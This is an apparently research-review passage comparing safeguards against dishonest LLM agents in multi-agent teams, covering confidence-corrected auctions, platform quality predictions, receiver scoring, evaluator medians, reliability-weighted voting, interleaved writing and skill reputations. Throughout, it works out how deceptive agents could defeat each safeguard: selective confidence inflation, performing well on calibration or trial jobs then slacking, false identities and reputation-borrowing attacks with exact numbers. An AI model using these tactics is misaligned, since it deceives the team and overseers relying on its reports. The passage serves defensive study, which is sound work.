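Bittensor's records show that validators copied scores, but not what they would have done under a different rule. In laboratory tests, researchers know which agents are dishonest and can run the same tasks with and without a safeguard. These tests may still overstate how well a safeguard works, because the people who design it usually choose the attack as well, and an attacker who had studied the safeguard might choose a better one.

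Payment on results, random audits and trimmed averages let agents make their own reports but limit the effect of false reports. Other safeguards change which information the team relies on.

### Correcting stated confidence

*Agora* describes an auction that corrects each agent's stated confidence before comparing bids. Each part of a job goes to the agent with the highest value of

b = pᵞ − β × C

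Here p is the agent's chance of success after the correction. C is a weighted sum of the agent's token price and its slowness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent γ is at most 1, and lower values make differences between high probabilities count for less. β sets how much C matters.

Suppose γ is 0.5, agent A has p = 0.90 and C = 0.8, and agent B has p = 0.81 and C = 0.1. When β is 0.001, as in the main tests, A wins by 0.948 to 0.900. When β is 0.1, B wins by 0.890 to 0.869.

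The system learns its corrections from public benchmarks with known answers. It groups similar tasks and works out, for each group, how often an agent is right when it states a given confidence. For one version of Grok 4.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.222 to 0.023.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
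|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (maths problems with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

When agents bid their raw confidence, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, because overconfident agents won tasks they then failed. The correction reversed this, although not all of the improvement came from better bids. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps accounts for 1.9 of the 3.8 points gained. Another 1.2 points appear to depend on giving the system the correct answers as it worked, which usually isn't possible in real use.

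Each auction had only two candidate models. Each model gave a number between 0 and 1 in response to a prompt that offered no reward for winning. The tests therefore show that the method corrects honest overconfidence, but no agent in them bid strategically.

Correction also works against an agent that always exaggerates in the same way. If an agent reports a 90% chance of success whenever its real chance is 60%, its record will show that it succeeded after 60% of those reports. The software then replaces 90% with 60%, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

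An agent that exaggerates selectively can still profit. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on 80 tasks and a 30% chance on another 20, but reports 90% for all of them. It would succeed on 78 of the 100, so the software treats each 90% report as 78%. If its only rival costs the same and succeeds 70% of the time, the exaggerator wins every task and the team completes 78. With honest reports, the rival would have done the 20 hard tasks and the team would have completed 86.

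Sorting tasks into groups would solve this problem if the 20 hard tasks formed their own group, since the agent's record in that group would show its 30% success rate. Sorting doesn't help if only the agent can tell which tasks are hard. An agent could also distort the correction by reporting 50% during calibration on tasks that it solves 80% of the time, which would lead the software to raise its later reports.

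### Predictions made by the platform

A team can avoid these tricks by not asking agents for their confidence. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which clients send requests to agents with different owners. A platform predicts the quality, cost and delay for every pairing of a request with an agent. It uses facts it can observe, such as the length of the prompt, how busy the agent is, and how much of the conversation the agent has already processed. After each job, it updates its predictions with the actual results.

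The platform then picks the set of pairings that maximizes total client value minus total cost. Each client pays the agent's cost plus a VCG charge.

In tests with small Llama and Qwen models, the normalized prediction errors were about 7% for quality, 9% for cost and 10% for delay. Compared with the cheapest of five alternatives, Liu and colleagues' system cost 27% less on one set of conversations, 3% more on a second and 16% less on a third. They report a saving of 35% on the first set, but they calculate it against a more expensive alternative.

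The paper's abstract claims to guarantee truthful reporting of capabilities, but its theorem covers only the clients. The paper assumes that agents report their costs honestly, on the grounds that the platform can calculate those costs from token counts and prices. But token counts and prices give what an agent charges, which may be more than the work costs its owner.

Liu and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of bidding, in which honest bidders earned more than those who always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. None of the dishonest bidders learned from experience or tried to mislead the platform's predictions. An agent might mislead them by working carefully on the trial jobs that the platform uses to form its first predictions, then putting less effort into later jobs. The platform would find out only gradually, and only if it could tell good answers from bad ones.

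### Who scores the answers

Stated confidence is even more dangerous when it decides how much an agent's answer counts. Under a method called CP-WBFT, agents exchange answers and favour those whose authors report high confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes that the receivers score the answers instead. In each round of this method, called Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent does the following:

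1. It rates its teammates' answers from 0 to 1.
2. It discards the lowest-rated answers, up to a fixed number F, but only if they score below its own.
3. It revises its own answer in the light of the rest.

Each agent needs enough connections for good answers to keep spreading after it discards F messages, though it doesn't need to be connected to every other agent. More connections allow a higher F but make the scoring prompts longer.

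*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests both methods on teams of seven agents. In the first two tests below, four stronger agents worked with two weaker ones and one saboteur. In the third, four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol worked with three saboteurs. Each saboteur gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often the stronger agents were right when every agent could hear from all the others.

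| Test | Before discussion | After, using stated confidence | After, using receivers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| HMMT-25 competition problems, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The figures for CP-WBFT come from the designers of a rival method, but its collapse is easy to explain, because a saboteur that claims certainty outranks every honest agent that reports some doubt.

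Receivers' scores mostly prevented damage rather than improving the answers. Of these three groups of stronger agents, only the one on MATH-500 gained from the discussion, and the GPT-5.6-sol agents would have done better without it. The method also takes n × (1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, so a team of seven that talks for six rounds needs 91 calls for one question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

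The saboteurs in these tests didn't try to write answers that would impress the scorers. A more skilful saboteur might manage to impress them, since longer arguments swayed the deciding models that Ko and colleagues tested. An honest agent that is too sure of its own wrong answer is another risk, because it will give correct answers low scores and discard them.

In Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, worker agents write answers, and separate evaluator agents that run on more capable models rate each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logic and agreement with known facts. The system combines each answer's ratings with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' ratings, and selects the answer with the highest result. If each evaluator gave only one number, the geometric median would be the ordinary median.

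On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, the selected answer was right 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with scores of 64 and 50 for systems that vote on a leader's proposal, but they didn't run those votes. They assumed that a team needing a two-thirds vote would accept the answer about a third of the way down the ranking, and that a team needing a simple majority would accept the middle one.

They also tested the system against dishonest evaluators, using a single question. Eight honest evaluators scored the answers alongside a growing number of dishonest ones, which gave full marks to a planted bad answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a good answer with six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though honest evaluators still outnumbered them.

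An ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood this attack. With eight honest evaluators and seven dishonest ones, the median is the lowest honest total for a good answer and the highest honest total for the bad one. In the scores that Jo and Park published, the two best answers, both correct, would have received 66 points each and the bad one 39. The geometric median can fail with fewer dishonest evaluators because it combines all five criteria at once. Seven identical sets of ratings pull it towards the same point, while the eight honest sets pull in slightly different directions.

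The bad answer was also easy to recognise, because the researchers had inserted an advertisement and changed some numbers. Ordinary mistakes were harder to detect. With only one dishonest evaluator, a wrong answer from an honest worker scored 83.0, not far below the winner's 88.2.

### Votes that count in reverse

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) weight agents' votes by their past accuracy, which neither receivers' scores nor the geometric median takes into account. They use teams of three models that discuss each question for three rounds. Their software counts only which answers each agent supported or opposed, and ignores arguments and stated confidence. It estimates each agent's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers, then weights that agent's votes by the log odds of its reliability, as in Shapley and Grofman's formula.

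On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Corrupted agents had estimated reliabilities of about 0.18 to 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the others.

Suppose two corrupted agents with a reliability of 0.2 vote "yes" and one honest agent with a reliability of 0.6 votes "no". Each corrupted vote multiplies the odds in favour of "no" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the honest vote multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the agents' errors are independent, the odds are 24 to 1 that "no" is right. If the corrupted agents always vote together, the second adds no information and the odds are 6 to 1, so "no" still wins with one vote against two.

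The table shows results on yes-or-no questions. The software also learns which wrong answers each agent tends to support in the more detailed version of the method.

| Method | No corrupted agents | One of three corrupted | Two of three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| One reliability figure per agent | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Detailed pattern of each agent's errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
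| Logistic regression on the same counts | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did nearly as well on these questions and slightly better on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The protection therefore seems to come mostly from having a track record for each agent, and less from the particular formula.

Two versions were more accurate with two corrupted agents than with none, which suggests that the attack was unusually easy to exploit. The corrupted agents proposed wrong answers 87 to 100% of the time, and on yes-or-no questions an agent that is almost always wrong reveals the right answer. Models that are normally right about 70% of the time could hardly be wrong that often unless someone had told them the answers.

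A less predictable saboteur could do more damage. If it behaves well on the 25 calibration questions, it keeps the team's trust until the software next updates its estimates. If it detects that its votes count in reverse, it can mislead the team by voting for the right answer. Stan and Napoletano also found that the method fails when different agents are corrupted on different questions.

The known answers are also essential. When software estimated reliability only from agreement among the agents, accuracy with two corrupted agents fell to 17.8%, because the software rated the two that agreed with each other as the reliable ones.

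Discussion made the attack more effective. With two corrupted agents and one reliability figure per agent, accuracy was about 74% after three rounds of discussion but 93% when the software counted only the opening votes. Honest agents had changed their positions when the corrupted ones challenged them.

Two rival methods were as accurate with corrupted agents as without them, but only because they took no input from the team. Self-MoA combines several answers from one model, and ArgLLMs uses one model to build and score arguments. When the researchers put a saboteur inside each method, Self-MoA's accuracy collapsed, and ArgLLMs became less accurate as the number of possible answers grew.

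### The limit on counting final answers

No method of counting final answers can protect a team against both a corrupt minority and a slight corrupt majority if it treats all agents and all answers alike. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, prove that such a rule can't meet both of these standards:

- When fewer than half the agents are corrupt, the rule picks the right answer more than half the time.
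- When the corrupt agents have the smallest possible majority, such as three out of five, the rule picks the right answer at least half the time.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same votes. In a team of five, three agents answer X and two answer Y. If the three are honest, X is right, and the first standard requires the rule to pick X more than half the time. If the three are corrupt, Y is right, but the rule receives the same five answers and still picks X more than half the time, so it is right less than half the time, which violates the second standard. The proof also covers rules that choose at random.

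Stan and Napoletano's method avoids this limit because it treats agents differently based on their records. A rule can also avoid it by using the reasoning behind each answer.

### Writing one answer together

*The Consensus Trap* proposes that agents share their reasoning while they are still working. They take turns extending a single unfinished answer, adding at most 100 tokens each time. This lets an honest agent correct a mistake before the group reaches a conclusion. The team produces five answers this way and picks the most common result.

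The researchers tested this with five models on six sets of maths and logic problems. Each team had five agents, and the corrupt agents' prompts confidently recommended a particular wrong answer. With one or two corrupt agents, interleaved writing was about as accurate as a majority vote on average. With three or four, its accuracy was 25.1 percentage points higher. For example, when three of five Llama 3.3 70B agents were corrupt, interleaved writing raised accuracy on a set of algebra questions from 11.1% to 68.5%.

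The method also did much better than a debate in which agents read one another's complete answers and revised their own. When most agents were corrupt, it scored 21.1 points higher on average, although the debate used twice as many tokens.

The extra protection can reduce accuracy when most agents are honest. With Qwen2.5-Coder and two corrupt agents, interleaved writing lowered accuracy on the same algebra questions from 81.2% to 64.1%. In a test with Mistral Small that reused earlier computation, interleaved writing took only about 10% longer than a majority vote.

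The corrupt agents in the main tests had received bad advice but no instruction to resist correction. On 32 questions, the researchers measured how each turn changed a model's preference for the right answer over the planted one. On average, an honest turn raised the log-odds by 0.352 and a corrupt turn lowered them by only 0.047, so three corrupt turns undid about a fifth of the progress from two honest ones. If each corrupt turn had had two-thirds the effect of an honest one, the group would have made no progress.

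A determined saboteur could interfere more aggressively. It could also write a false conclusion and end the shared answer during its own turn, since the procedure stops when an agent marks the answer as finished. This difference may explain why sharing reasoning helped here but hurt in Stan and Napoletano's tests, where the corrupted agents had instructions to argue against the truth. Interleaved writing looks more promising when agents have been misled than when they are trying to mislead others.

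### Reputation for each skill

Track records can also help a team decide which agent gets a task. One overall score per agent hides differences between skills, so *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies separate scores for each skill. It uses published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps such as a phone, a notebook and a payment service.

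According to one calculation, giving each task to the agent with the best record in the relevant app would solve 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 48.8% if the agent with the best overall record did them all. The calculation used the same 168 tasks to choose the agents and to measure their success, which tends to exaggerate the gain. On a harder set of tasks, scoring agents separately for each app made almost no difference.

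An agent may have few results in a particular skill, or none. A team can fill the gap with its results in a related skill:

score = (n₁ × o₁ + β × n₂ × o₂) / (n₁ + β × n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of tasks the agent has done in the skill the team needs, and o₁ is its average result on them. n₂ and o₂ are the corresponding values for the related skill, and β is the weight given to each related result. Xia and Wang use β = 0.1, so ten related results count as much as one direct result.

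This formula makes it easy for an agent to win work it can't do. Suppose an honest agent has succeeded at 90% of its phone tasks and 90% of its note-taking tasks, so its phone score is 0.9. An attacker has succeeded at one note-taking task and done no phone tasks. Its phone score is (0.1 × 1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1) = 1, so it gets the phone tasks. β cancels out, so lowering it doesn't help unless it is set to zero. Limiting the number of easy tasks an agent can do doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only one.

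When Xia and Wang simulated this attack on the AppWorld records, an agent that couldn't do phone tasks took all of them. The average loss on those tasks rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's note-taking record was real, so checking it wouldn't have exposed the attack.

The researchers also tried having the formula borrow only between skills that are correlated in the data. This didn't stop the attack, because agents that were good at note-taking did tend to be good at phone tasks.

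Only one of the defences Xia and Wang tested brought the loss back to 0. It was a rule that an agent can't use results from a related skill until it has at least one result in the skill itself. Xia and Wang acknowledge that attackers can get around the rule with more work. In the example, the attacker could do one phone task and fail it. After m successful easy note-taking tasks, its phone score would be 0.1m/(1 + 0.1m), which is above 0.9 once m reaches 91. Without the rule, the attack took only one easy task. The rule also means that a team has to give honest newcomers a trial task before it can use their other experience.

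### False names, ledgers and mediators

Extra identities make a reputation system easier to attack. In Xia and Wang's simulation, an attacker that split 24 easy results among up to six names still captured the phone tasks, because each name needed only one.

Xia and Wang cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman (2005) that no reputation system that treats all identities symmetrically can rule out gains from false names. A team can reduce those gains by making identities difficult to obtain or by giving more trust to members it already knows, but both measures make it harder for honest newcomers to join.

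DecentLLMs stores each request on a shared blockchain ledger, together with the answers, the scores and the agents' signatures, so an agent can't later deny what it signed. Jo and Park suggest using these records to reorganise the groups of workers and evaluators, but they didn't test this. The signed records can still contain false claims or come from agents using false names. In the prototype, evaluators took about 221 seconds to reach agreement on a request, regardless of how many of them were dishonest.

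IEMAS relies on mediators, called hubs, which check identities, admit agents, count tokens and calculate payments. A hub can apply one set of bids to everyone, so a dishonest agent can't gain by sending different bids to different teammates. In a simulation with 100 agents and 200 tasks, dividing the market among several hubs greatly reduced computing time and only slightly reduced the total value of the matches. However, Liu and colleagues assume that the hubs are trustworthy, and they didn't test a hub that favours its owner's agents. A team that depends on a hub is also only partly self-organizing.

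### Safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Misreport it addresses | Main assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected confidence (Agora) | Consistent exaggeration | Agents go on reporting as they did during calibration | Selective exaggeration |
| Platform predictions (IEMAS) | Agents' claims about their own quality, and clients' false bids | The platform is honest and can judge results | Overcharging, and agents that get worse after the trial jobs |
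| Receivers' scores (Self-Anchored Consensus) | False claims of certainty | Agents can recognise a good answer | Persuasive wrong answers |
| Median of evaluators' scores (DecentLLMs) | Biased scores | Most evaluators are honest and competent | Errors that evaluators share, and evaluators under false names |
| Weights that can turn negative | Votes that are repeatedly wrong | Some answers are known, and agents behave consistently | Agents that change their behaviour |
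| Interleaved writing | Wrong answers from a misled majority | Misled agents accept corrections | Determined saboteurs |
| Skill reputation that requires direct evidence | Good records used to win work in untested skills | Results are verifiable and identities are costly | Many easy successes combined with one failure |
| Signed ledger | Denial or alteration of earlier claims | Signatures are secure | False claims that agents sign |
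| Payment on results | Overstated ability | The checker is reliable and agents can pay fines | Work that fools the checker |
| Random audits with a pivot charge | Confidence inflated to win selection | The platform knows what selection is worth | Benefits that the platform can't measure |
| Trimmed averages | Extreme numbers | The number of liars is limited | False numbers within the honest range |
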